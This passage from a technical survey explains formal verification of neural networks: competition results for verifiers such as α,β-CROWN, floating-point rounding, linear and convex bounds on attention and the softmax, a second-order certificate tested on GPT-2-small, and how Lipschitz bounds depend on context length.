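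In practice, good bounds settle most questions long before the verifier has tried all the cases. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, have 300 neurons and so up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) cases. The original attempts to verify their safety properties took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers now answer all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question.

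The competition results also give a rough measure of how much splitting contributes. One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that are true, while the best verifiers proved all 139.

Exponential growth in computation still limits verifiers on harder questions. In another benchmark, the leading verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them. In one pair of networks, the failure rate was 6.6% for the narrower network and 14.3% for the wider one.

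Splitting the input ranges works best when a network has few inputs, and the ACAS Xu networks have only five. The embeddings of a ten-token prompt for GPT-2-small contain 7,680 numbers. Halving the range of each number once would produce about 10²³¹² cases, so a verifier has to be very selective about what it splits.

### What the best verifiers can do

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition. It combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound and cutting planes, and it runs on graphics processors. Its score was 2,344 out of a possible 2,400, and it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck came a close second with 2,278.6 points. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

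The networks in the competition range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier called VGG-16, is slightly bigger than GPT-2-small. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for VGG-16, most in less than half a minute, though the last three took more than 16 minutes each. Some of these properties let only one pixel change, which keeps the set of activations small, and VGG-16 has no attention. So parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

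Two benchmarks come closer to language models. One, vit_2023, contains two vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They have two and three layers, three attention heads per layer, and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, so GPT-2-small is more than 1,600 times as large. The designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, with a simpler operation. The verifier has to prove that the network gives an image the same label when every colour value may change by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

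The safenlp_2024 benchmark, from Casadio and colleagues, uses their medical queries and robot questions. It reduces each sentence's vector to 30 numbers, and the network being verified has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. As in their study, the verifier must prove that the network gives the same label to every point in a box around a sentence and its altered versions.

| Verifier | vit_2023: proved (of 200) | safenlp_2024: proved (of 1,080) | safenlp_2024: counterexample found |
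|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 418 | 662 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 418 | 662 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 387 | 660 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 161 | 662 |
| ACT | 200 | 139 | 585 |

On safenlp_2024, the two leading verifiers settled every question, each within 20 seconds. In 61% of the boxes, they found a point that the classifier gets wrong. When the incomplete verifier in Casadio and colleagues' study failed to prove a box safe, the cause could have been loose bounds or a real error. Complete verifiers remove this doubt for small networks. But as with the guardrail classifiers, the result doesn't cover the model that produces the vectors, and a misclassified point may not correspond to any text.

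The leading verifiers did much worse on the vision transformers. α,β-CROWN did not resolve 77 of the 200 questions, although the networks are tiny by modern standards. The benchmark's designers had removed images that basic CROWN could easily verify, so the remaining ones are harder than average. They had also removed images for which they could find a counterexample, so all the remaining questions might be provable.

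ACT apparently proved all 200 in about a second each, including many that no other verifier could settle. This result may be genuine, but the competition offers little evidence either way. On safenlp_2024, ACT proved only a third of the boxes that the leaders did, and on two other benchmarks it received ten penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The designers of vit_2023 warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers, because a false proof is hard to notice when nobody has a counterexample.

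Other benchmarks test soundness more directly. One contains hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss, and α,β-CROWN received its only main-track penalty on that benchmark. A stronger safeguard, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, would require every verifier to output a proof that an independent program can check.

None of these networks generates text. A verifier for an autoregressive model would have to handle larger transformers than those in vit_2023 and repeat the analysis for every token.

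### Proofs about real numbers, models that round

The rules above treat activations as exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. Many language models run in bfloat16, a format that stores numbers to between two and three significant decimal digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 and rounding to bfloat16 therefore gives 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two ones first gives 258. The result depends on the order of additions, which differs between chips and software libraries.

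Rounding in either the verifier or the deployed network can undermine a certificate. The verifier may round a bound inward and so exclude a point that the network can reach. It can avoid this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Rounding in the deployed network makes it compute a slightly different function from the one in the proof. To cover that function, each rule must allow for the rounding error of its operation, which widens the bounds. PyRAT's developers say that their tool is sound for floating-point numbers when it runs on ordinary processors, but they do not claim this for graphics processors.

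The problem surfaced in the competition a year earlier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, so the tools were scored twice, once without any tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed violating the property by up to one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of answers marked incorrect rose from 62 to 495. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, which relies on sampling and doesn't claim to be sound, but 51 of the additional errors came from other tools.

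A tolerance also creates a logical problem, because a property may be true as written but false once the limits are slightly relaxed. One verifier could then prove it while another produced an accepted counterexample, and both would be right. For 2026, the organisers required the input of every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted set, and they ran the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts and can overturn another tool's proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the result can't be used against a proof.

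Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. It makes the scoring reproducible, but the reference software also rounds, so its output may differ from the real-number result that most verifiers analyze.

A tiny rounding error can change a language model's whole continuation. Under greedy decoding, two tokens may have almost equal scores, and rounding on a different chip may reverse their order. The model then processes different text and computes different activations. A certificate must therefore specify the number format, software and hardware it covers, or its bounds must be wide enough to allow for either token.

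## What makes attention hard to bound?

The rules so far cover weighted sums with fixed weights and functions of a single number, such as ReLU. Attention needs additional rules because it multiplies activations by other activations and applies the softmax to a whole list of scores at once.

GPT-2-small runs attention 12 times in parallel in every layer. Each of these copies, called a head, has its own learned weights and works with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. For the newest token, with query *q*, a head computes a score s_j and a weight a_j for each token *j* so far, and then its output *y*:

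s_j = q·k_j / √64

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_l exp(s_l)

y = Σ_j a_j v_j

The query *q* is computed from the newest token, so it varies with the text, and each score is a sum of 64 products in which both factors can change. If *q* were fixed, each score would be a weighted sum of the key's numbers, and the interval formula would bound it exactly when those numbers vary independently. The scores then go through the softmax, and the last line again multiplies two varying quantities.

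### Bounding a product

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, extended CROWN's linear bounds to attention. They enclose each product *xy* between two planes. If *x* is at least l_x and *y* is at least l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives a lower plane:

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y

The same argument with (x − l_x)(u_y − y) gives an upper plane:

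xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y

For *x* and *y* between −1 and 1, the lower plane for the product *xy* is −x − y − 1. It matches the product exactly along two edges of the square, but at (1, 1) it is −3 while the product is 1. The true minimum over the square is −1, so for a single product the plane gives a looser lower bound than a plain interval. It is useful only because it retains the terms in *x* and *y*, which may cancel against later terms.

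The opposite corner gives a second valid lower plane, x + y − 1. The larger of the two is a tighter bound than either, but it has a crease, and a method that propagates linear bounds can't use it. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, get around this by writing the larger of two planes f₁ and f₂ as

max(f₁, f₂) = f₁ + ReLU(f₂ − f₁)

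Replacing the ReLU with a lower line αz, where α is between 0 and 1, gives the blend (1 − α)f₁ + αf₂, which is a valid lower plane for the product. Setting α = 0 gives Shi and colleagues' plane. In the example, α = ½ gives the constant −1, which is the exact minimum. An optimiser can choose a separate α for each product, as α-CROWN chooses the slopes for ReLU.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,400 verification tasks for classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. The provable radius barely changed with one layer, but grew by a factor of up to 3.6 with six layers and up to about 2.7 on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT. These factors are best cases, not averages. The only outside baseline was the 2020 method, which did better than the optimised version in one case. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026), by Huang, Wei and colleagues,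 covers the same products. One of its two rules first bounds a product by quadratic functions, then takes tangents to get adjustable planes.

### Carrying the bounds through the layers

CROWN traces every neuron's bounds back to the input. This takes a lot of computation with attention because each token's vector depends on every token it attends to. Shi and colleagues calculate that a network with *m* successive operations and *n* tokens requires on the order of *m*²*n*² coefficient matrices. Working forward instead, by expressing each neuron's bounds directly in terms of the embeddings that may change, takes only about *mn* matrices but gives looser bounds. Shi and colleagues' method works forward through the attention layers and backward through everything else, which takes about *m*²*n* matrices.

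In a comparison on small models trained on Yelp reviews, the backward method took 140 seconds and certified an average radius of 0.947, while the forward method took 12 seconds and certified 0.599. The mixed method nearly matched the backward method's radius, at 0.946, in 26 seconds. This saving depends on allowing only a few words to change, because the forward expressions need coefficients for every changed embedding. Shi and colleagues changed one or two words, whereas in a certificate about all continuations, every generated token can change.

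The main experiments used transformers with up to three layers and four heads per layer, trained on Yelp and on SST, a collection of film reviews. Shi and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation because this division loosened the bounds. They left out BERT because it was too hard to verify tightly. The table shows how far one word's embedding could move in any direction before the proof failed, averaged over ten sentences. For comparison, it also gives the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changed the predicted label.

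| Layers | Yelp: certified radius | Yelp: radius from intervals | Yelp: nearest harmful word | SST: certified radius | SST: nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 0.00031 | 1.005 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.00000022 | 1.103 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.00000000071 | 1.090 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

With interval bounds, the certified radius shrinks by roughly a factor of a thousand with each added layer at first, and by a factor of several hundred after that. Linear bounds do far better, but as layers are added, the certified radius on Yelp still falls from 48% to 7% of the distance to the nearest word that changes the label. The true safe radius may be smaller than that distance, since the label could also change at a point between two words. But the distance barely changes with depth, which suggests that most of the decline comes from the bounds.

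Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) returned to zonotopes in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*. The variables of an ordinary zonotope vary independently, which suits a box but not a ball, the set of points within a fixed distance of an embedding. In 256 dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Their tool, DeepT, therefore adds variables whose combined size is limited, and has rules for carrying the resulting sets through dot products and the softmax. It certified radii on average 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. It also certified long sentences against every combination of synonym replacements, 100 to 1,000 times faster than checking the combinations one by one.

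### Bounding the softmax

Both methods break the softmax into simpler steps. They enclose each exponential between straight lines, add the results, and then enclose the reciprocal of the sum in the same way. Errors from bounding the exponentials carry over into the bound on the reciprocal. DeepT also uses the fact that the attention weights sum to one, which the 2020 method does not use.

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaces straight-line bounds on softmax with curves. A lower bound may be any convex function and an upper bound any concave one, because standard optimisation methods can still handle the set between them. The paper derives one pair of curves from the exponentials and the reciprocal, and another from the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, which is convex.

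The difference is large even with two tokens. Suppose that the second score minus the first, *x*, lies between −2 and 2. The first token's weight is 1 / (1 + eˣ), which runs from 0.119 to 0.881 and equals 0.5 at x = 0. At that midpoint, their formulas give:

| Rule | Lower bound at x = 0 | Upper bound at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Curves from exponentials and reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
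| Curves from the log of the sum | 0.324 | 0.665 |

At the midpoint, the upper straight line is higher than the weight's maximum on the interval. Wei and colleagues prove that the logarithmic upper bound is always at least as tight as the other two. They prove the same for the lower bound only for two scores, and with more scores there are exceptions, though few in their experiments.

Another rule, from *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), uses polynomial zonotopes, in which the variables ε may be multiplied together and raised to powers. These sets suit attention scores in principle, because the product of two polynomials is another polynomial. But the number of terms grows, so the tool must repeatedly simplify the set and enclose whatever it drops. For the softmax, Xie and Alanwar approximate the logarithmic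 form with polynomials and add a proven bound on the error.

They present this as the first polynomial rule for the softmax and describe earlier sound methods as linear. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the softmax has no sound treatment for sets at all, but that is wrong because DeepT, which they cite, had one in 2021. Calling all earlier methods linear isn't quite right either, since the bounds of Wei and colleagues are curved. But those curves are made of exponentials, logarithms and reciprocals, so neither DeepT nor the work of Wei and colleagues contradicts the narrower claim to the first polynomial rule.

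How much polynomials improve on linear approximations depends on what is measured. In one test, Xie and Alanwar took three scores centred on 1.5, 0 and −1 and asked how far all of them could move before the first weight might stop being the largest. The exact answer is 0.75. They proved 0.456 with intervals, 0.614 with their best linear version and 0.622 with a polynomial of degree four. The test is artificial, because softmax preserves order and comparing the raw scores gives 0.75 directly. Polynomials improved the shape of the output set much more. In a prototype whose errors Xie and Alanwar measured rather than bounded, the set had 6.3 times the true area with a linear rule and 1.3 times with a polynomial of degree eight.

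### The exact answer for independent scores

A verifier usually needs a bound on a weighted sum of the attention weights, rather than on each weight separately. When CROWN works backward to an attention layer, it already has an interval for each score and a coefficient c_j for each weight a_j, which measures how much that weight affects the quantity being bounded. It then needs the lowest possible value of Σ c_j a_j. Earlier methods enclose the softmax first and apply the coefficients afterwards. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) uses the coefficients from the start and finds the minimum exactly.

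Writing y_j for exp(s_j), the quantity becomes

Σ_j c_j y_j / Σ_j y_j

This is a weighted average of the coefficients. Raising a token's score pulls the average toward that token's coefficient, so minimizing the average means raising every score whose coefficient is below it and lowering every score whose coefficient is above it. At the minimum, each score can sit at one end of its interval, which gives 2ᴷ combinations for *K* scores. But when the coefficients are sorted from lowest to highest, the raised scores come first, so only *K* + 1 candidates remain. The algorithm sorts the coefficients, computes all the candidates in one pass with running sums and returns the smallest. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of tokens.

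Suppose three tokens have coefficients 0, 0.5 and 1, and each score lies between −1 and 1. A score of −1 contributes e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, and a score of 1 contributes e ≈ 2.718.

| Raised scores | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5 × 0.368 + 0.368) / (3 × 0.368) | 0.5 |
| First | (0.5 × 0.368 + 0.368) / (2.718 + 2 × 0.368) | 0.160 |
| First and second | (0.5 × 2.718 + 0.368) / (2 × 2.718 + 0.368) | 0.298 |
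| All | (0.5 × 2.718 + 2.718) / (3 × 2.718) | 0.5 |

The true minimum of the attention output is 0.160. Bounding each weight separately, between 0.063 and 0.787, gives a lower bound of only 0.095. Requiring the weights to sum to one raises the bound to 0.138. It is still too low because the separate bounds allow the first, second and third weights to be 0.787, 0.150 and 0.063, which cannot occur together.

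Rezazadeh and Davoodi built the algorithm into a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small attention models that classify images. One model distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, with each image cut into 16 patches that serve as tokens. When every pixel could change by up to 0.03, ordinary CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images and the new verifier certified 77.8%. With 49 patches, the shares were 46.5% for ordinary CROWN and 92.5% for the new verifier. On all ten digits, at the same pixel change, ordinary CROWN certified 0.1% and the new verifier only 1.2%.

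The advantage also shrinks when more of the network follows the attention step. For a model of clothing images with a complete transformer layer, taking the better of the old and new bounds for each comparison raised the certified share of all test images from 5.6% to 14.0% at a pixel change of 0.02. But the method is fast. In selected tests on small attention models, it took less than 0.1 seconds per case, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 seconds for α-CROWN and several minutes for a verifier that splits the problem into subproblems.

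Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that no sound method that uses only the coefficients and the score intervals can do better. The result is exact when every score can take any value in its interval regardless of the others. A real network may be unable to produce most of those combinations, and the coefficients come from bounds on values that also vary.

### When a score and its value move together

A token's score and its value both come from the same vector, so they can't vary independently. Suppose that a head reads two tokens, one with score 0 and value 0, the other with score *t* and value 1 − *t*, where *t* lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The output is

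(1 − t) / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

and its maximum is 0.523, at t = −0.1. A method that bounds scores and values separately combines the largest weight, which needs t = 0.1, with the largest value, which needs t = −0.1. It gets 0.577. The error of 0.055 is larger than the entire range of the output, which is 0.050. Halving the range of *t* roughly halves both numbers, so the bound is no better in relative terms.

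Ataei (2026) calls a bound of this kind first-order in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, and proves with a similar example that score intervals and value ranges alone can never give better than a first-order bound. Halving the permitted change divides the error of a second-order bound by four but only halves the output's range, so the relative error approaches zero as the change shrinks.

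Ataei considers one head and one direction in which to read its output, for instance the direction perpendicular to a plane that bounds the forbidden region. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case turns out to be easy to compute. Let h_j be the value of token *j* along the chosen direction. The output can reach a level λ exactly when some choice of tokens satisfies

Σ_j exp(s_j)(h_j − λ) ≥ 0

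With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so the verifier can maximise each term separately and add the results. It then searches for the λ at which the sum is zero. In the example, this is λ = 0.523, the true maximum. The method is efficient for boxes, zonotopes and ellipsoids, and also returns the tokens that produce the worst case. On GPT-2-small it took a median of 0.13 seconds per head and test case.

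A list of allowed token substitutions is just as manageable, even if the query can change, because the verifier can try each candidate for the query separately. Ten tokens with five candidates each give almost ten million texts. The verifier instead solves five problems, each with a fixed query, which together involve only 225 pairs of a query candidate and another token's candidate. For synonyms, this would give an exact answer, whereas Ladner and Althoff enclose the synonyms in convex shapes. But the terms separate only if each token's vector depends on its own word alone. This holds in the first layer, while in every later layer a token's vector also contains information from the tokens before it.

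### Why a varying query is hard

Difficulty returns when the query and a key both vary within boxes. Let the query have coordinates u₁ and u₂ and the key w₁ and w₂, each between −1 and 1, and let the score be

u₁w₁ + u₁w₂ + u₂w₁ − u₂w₂

Each product in the score u₁w₁ + u₁w₂ + u₂w₁ − u₂w₂ contributes at most 1, so bounding them separately gives 4, but the true maximum is 2. The score equals u₁(w₁ + w₂) + u₂(w₁ − w₂), and it reaches its maximum at a corner, where every coordinate is −1 or 1. At every corner, one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. For a known query, matching signs gives the best key. Finding the best query can require trying all its sign patterns, and with 64 coordinates there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of them.

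Probably no efficient algorithm can find an attention head's exact worst case in every instance. Ataei proves that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class NP. The proof encodes a graph in the head's weights, so that choosing signs for the query and the key amounts to dividing the graph's nodes into two groups. The highest score then gives the largest number of edges that can run between the groups. Finding that number is the maximum cut problem, which is known to be NP-hard. Because the values in the construction are fixed and the output rises with the score, a method that found the head's exact worst case would also solve the graph problem. The construction needs only two tokens, one of which supplies the query.

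Even approximate bounds can be hard to compute. Ataei also proves that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound within 1/200 of the output's range for all heads whose score can move by an amount between 1.12 and 2. Softmax weights depend on the exponential of the scores, so a change of this size can multiply the ratio of two weights by about 3 to 7.

These results concern the worst heads one could construct, and trained heads may be easier to bound. They also depend on the shape of the sets. If the two tokens vary within balls centred on zero and the values are fixed, a standard matrix calculation gives the largest score. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is for balls with more tokens or varying values. Still, the difficulty in the proofs comes from the product of query and key. Rezazadeh and Davoodi found that with independent scores and fixed values, bounding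 the softmax takes only a sort.

### A second-order certificate on GPT-2

Since exact answers are out of reach in general, Ataei constructs a relaxation that bounds products jointly. It introduces a new unknown for every product of two varying quantities, including each attention weight times the movement of its own token. It then requires the matrix of these unknowns to have no negative eigenvalues, a condition that every matrix of actual products satisfies. For the four-product score above, this kind of relaxation gives 2.83, which is closer to the true value of 2 than the 4 from separate bounds. Further constraints describe the softmax, bounding the exponential from below by the exact function and from above by a chord.

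The resulting bound is second-order for boxes, balls and ellipsoids. Ataei gives an example in which its error shrinks only quadratically, so the analysis cannot guarantee a faster rate. A user who halves the permitted error has to shrink the certified radius by a factor of about 1.4, whereas a user of a first-order method may have to halve it.

Ataei tested the certificate on all 144 heads of GPT-2-small with five short prompts. The vector of every token that a head reads, including the newest, could move within a ball whose radius was a fixed fraction of the vector's length. The table gives the median overestimate for the fifth token as a multiple of how much the head's output can actually move. A value of 1 means the overestimate is as large as the movement itself.

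| Permitted movement | Intervals | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.019 |
| 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

In case-by-case comparisons, CROWN's error was typically 8 times as large as the certificate's at the smallest radius and 22 times as large at the largest. With the query held fixed, the factor was between four and five. The certificate was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons, even though CROWN used the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues. The certificate was also slower, taking a median of 22 seconds per case when the query varied, while CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds and α-CROWN less than a second.

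The certificate also depends on a numerical solver, which gives only an approximate answer. In a preliminary run on small artificial heads, 230 of 60,154 answers were below a value the head could reach, so treating them as upper bounds would have produced false proofs. Ataei therefore uses the solver's output to compute a separate bound, which allows for rounding and holds however inaccurate the solver was. On GPT-2, this typically raised the bound by only a few ten-millionths.

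The analysis covers only very small changes to the input vectors. GPT-2's attention scores are highly sensitive to their inputs, and according to Ataei, the second-order analysis works well only for changes up to about 0.4% of a vector's length. At 1%, 94% of the tested cases fell into a range of score changes where every method had given loose bounds on the artificial heads. Splitting score intervals into cases recovered much of the lost precision there, but required 24 solver runs per head. Replacing a token with a different one generally moves its vector much further than 1%, so these results cover small disturbances to one text, not changes from one text to another.

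### The price of bounding one operation at a time

Better slopes can't fix CROWN's loose bounds here. Layer normalisation, which precedes each attention step in GPT-2, shows why. It computes the variance of a token's 768 numbers, which is an average of squares. Suppose the vector starts with zero variance and can move up to a distance ρ in any direction. The squares of the changes then add up to at most ρ². A method that bounds each square separately has to allow every coordinate to change by ρ at once, which would exceed that total. After accounting for the subtraction of the mean, Ataei calculates that the separate bounds overestimate the variance by a factor of 767.

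Salman and colleagues showed that relaxing neurons one at a time limits how precise a verifier can be. Ataei proves a related limit for the curved part of a function, which is what remains after subtracting its best linear approximation at the starting point. A method that encloses operations separately between linear bounds must allow for the sum of their largest individual curvatures, whereas the true function reaches only the largest value of the combined curvature, in which some terms may cancel. For a single layer of operations, the minimum total allowance is the same for any choice of slopes. On one prompt, up to 500 rounds of slope optimisation changed the typical ratio between α-CROWN's error and the certificate's by less than 0.1%.

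Ataei tested the prediction on complete layers of a trained model, GPT-2-small, by letting one token move slightly and examining the curved part of the layer's effect on heads in the next layer. Separate bounds were predicted to be too large by a median factor of 140, with a range of 33 to 722. For movements of up to 0.1%, CROWN's bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times as large as the predicted sums. The heads with the most predicted looseness were almost always the ones where CROWN was loosest.

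The factor of 140 applies only to the curved part. For tiny movements the linear part dominates, and bound propagation handles it well. The curved part grows with the square of the movement, so it comes to dominate as the set of activations widens.

### From one head to a whole model

Ataei's certificate assumes that the set of vectors a head reads is known. For a head in the first layer, the verifier can derive that set from the permitted tokens. A head in the second layer reads vectors that the first layer has mixed, and their exact set is neither a ball nor a box, so the verifier has to enclose it in a simpler shape. That shape discards some of the links between tokens and includes vectors that the model can't produce. The next layer then starts with a wider set and larger possible score changes, and all the methods lose precision under those conditions.

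The certificate also skips layer normalisation, because the tokens move only after normalisation. A proof for the model would have to include this step and the feed-forward network in every layer. Shi and colleagues avoided the hardest part of normalisation by changing the model, and so did Liu and colleagues in their standard transformers. Changing the model isn't an option when the certificate has to cover one already in use.

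Each run of the certificate bounds the output in one direction, but the next layer needs bounds on the whole vector. Bounding the 64 numbers that a head computes takes 128 runs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum of each, so all 144 heads take 18,432 runs. At 22 seconds each, these would take almost five days for the fifth token of a text. Ataei reports a median of 382 seconds per run for the thirteenth token, which would bring the total to more than 80 days. The runs within a layer could proceed in parallel, but they can't start until the previous layer's runs finish. The verifier also needs bounds for the earlier tokens, because later layers use their keys and values too.

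Ataei lists certification through several layers as the first task for further work. The proposed method is to treat all the curved operations in a layer together, as the certificate already does within a head. A smaller version of the relaxation, whose size grows linearly with the number of tokens, should require less computation, but Ataei has not measured how much precision it loses. Another proposal is to train models so that their heads are easier to certify, which would help only with future models.

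## How do the bounds change as the context grows?

Ataei ran the second-order certificate on the fifth, ninth and thirteenth tokens of short prompts, but GPT-2-small accepts up to 1,024 tokens. For a single pass over *n* given tokens, a longer context does not necessarily loosen the bounds. If each token's vector may move by a fixed amount, the worst-case change in a head's output need not grow with *n*. Some published results seem to contradict this because they measure movement across the whole sequence. The verifier's workload still grows at least with the square of *n*.

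### How fast attention's output can change

The Lipschitz constant of a function *f* is the smallest number *K* for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. It gives a very simple certificate. If the input moves by at most ρ, the output moves by at most Kρ, so an activation that starts farther than Kρ from the forbidden region can't enter it.

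In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) prove that ordinary dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Take three tokens that are single numbers, 0, *c* and −*c*, and let the score of two tokens be their product. The token at 0 gives all three the same weight, so its output is their average, 0. If it moves slightly towards *c*, its score with *c* rises and its score with −*c* falls, and its output changes at a rate of (2*c*² + 1) / 3. That rate is 1 for *c* = 1 and 67 for *c* = 10, and no constant bounds it for every *c*.

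The vectors inside a real model can't grow without limit. In GPT-2, layer normalisation keeps every vector that attention reads within some distance *R* of the origin, where *R* depends only on the learned parameters. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) add in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that a model's input space is finite.

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) bound the constant under this restriction in *How Smooth Is Attention?* Let *A* be the matrix that turns two token vectors into a score, *x*ᵀ*A*x_j, and let *V* be the matrix that turns a token vector into a value. Let ‖A‖ and ‖V‖ be the largest factors by which these matrices can stretch a vector. For one head in a model that generates text, the Lipschitz constant is at most

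√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n)

which grows like the square root of *n*. For attention that also reads later tokens, Castin and colleagues prove that the constant can reach √(n − 1) / 2 when *V* leaves vectors unchanged. With parameters like those of GPT-2 and BERT, this holds at any length a computer could process, so √n is the true worst-case rate.

They also give a bound that does not contain *n*:

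‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) e^(2‖A‖R²)

The bound is vacuous in practice. The reported measurements imply that ‖A‖R² is on the order of 100 or more in GPT-2 and BERT, and at 100 the exponential in the bound is about 10⁸⁷.

On ordinary text, an attention layer's sensitivity to small input changes grows more slowly with context length than in the worst case. Castin and colleagues cut *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles into pieces of 2 to 100 tokens and ran them through BERT and an untrained GPT-2. For each piece, they computed how strongly an attention layer amplifies the most damaging small change to its input. The amplification grew roughly like n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens. At that rate, going from 100 tokens to a million would multiply it by 10, compared with 100 at the worst-case rate, but we can't tell from this experiment whether the trend continues that far.

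In the trained GPT-2, the amplification sometimes grew faster than √n. This does not contradict the theorem, which holds *R* fixed. Castin and colleagues suspect that longer inputs to this model also had larger token vectors. In the other models, they reached the √n rate with artificial inputs made of one vector and n − 1 copies of another. These inputs need not correspond to any text.

### One budget for the sequence or one for each token

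Ataei writes that the constants of the softmax do not depend on the number of tokens, which seems hard to square with √n. The two results use different budgets. Let ε_j be the movement of token *j*'s vector. Castin and colleagues set one budget for the whole sequence,

√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + … + ‖ε_n‖²) ≤ ρ

and combine the movements of all *n* outputs in the same way. Ataei gives each token its own budget,

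‖ε_j‖ ≤ ρ for every *j*

and bounds the output at one position. The difference is easiest to see when the attention weights stay fixed, the values equal the token vectors, and every token can read every other:

| Attention pattern | Budget | Largest movement of one output | Largest movement of all outputs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens read only token 1 | Whole sequence | ρ | √n ρ |
| All tokens read only token 1 | Per token | ρ | √n ρ |
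| All tokens read all tokens equally | Whole sequence | ρ / √n | ρ |
| All tokens read all tokens equally | Per token | ρ | √n ρ |

When every token copies token 1, each output moves only as far as token 1 does. The factor √n comes from combining *n* such movements. A forbidden region applies to one hidden state at a time, so a certificate needs to bound the movement of one output, which never exceeds ρ in these examples. A per-token budget also suits text better, because replacing a word moves its embedding by a distance that doesn't depend on the number of other words.

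The conclusion survives when the weights can change too. Writing primes for the quantities after the movement, the change in a head's output is

y′ − y = Σ_j a′_j (v′_j − v_j) + Σ_j (a′_j − a_j) v_j

The weights sum to one, so the first sum is at most ‖V‖ρ however many tokens there are. For the second sum, Ataei proves that the changes in all the weights together, Σ_j |a′_j − a_j|, never exceed the largest change in any one score. A score changes by at most 2‖A‖Rρ, because the query's token and the key's token can each move by ρ. No value is longer than ‖V‖R, which gives

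‖y′ − y‖ ≤ ‖V‖ (1 + 2‖A‖R²) ρ

with no *n* in it. Ataei's bound on the error of a simpler, first-order certificate has the same character. It is the largest score range times half the spread of the values. A longer context can still matter indirectly, since each extra token is another chance for an unusually sensitive score.

Applying the whole-sequence constant to a per-token question gives a very loose bound. If *n* tokens each move by ρ, their combined perturbation has size √n ρ, and the constant contributes another factor of √n, so the bound grows like *n*. With ‖A‖R² = 100 and 1,024 tokens, this bound is about 177,000 ‖V‖ρ, while the per-token bound is 201 ‖V‖ρ.

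Even at 201, the per-token bound becomes vacuous once each token may move by about 1% of *R*, because two outputs of the head can never be more than 2‖V‖R apart. This results from the sensitivity of the scores, which affects a ten-token prompt as much as one with ten thousand tokens.

Kim and colleagues found that the choice of norm has a similar effect in a redesigned attention layer. The layer scores two tokens by the distance between them instead of a dot product, and it has a Lipschitz constant even on unbounded inputs. Their bound on this constant grows like log *n* when they measure the largest change in any single coordinate, but like √n log *n* in the whole-sequence norm. Going from a thousand tokens to a million raises the single-coordinate bound by a factor of about 2.4 and the whole-sequence bound by a factor of more than 70.

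### When the number of tokens cancels, and when it doesn't

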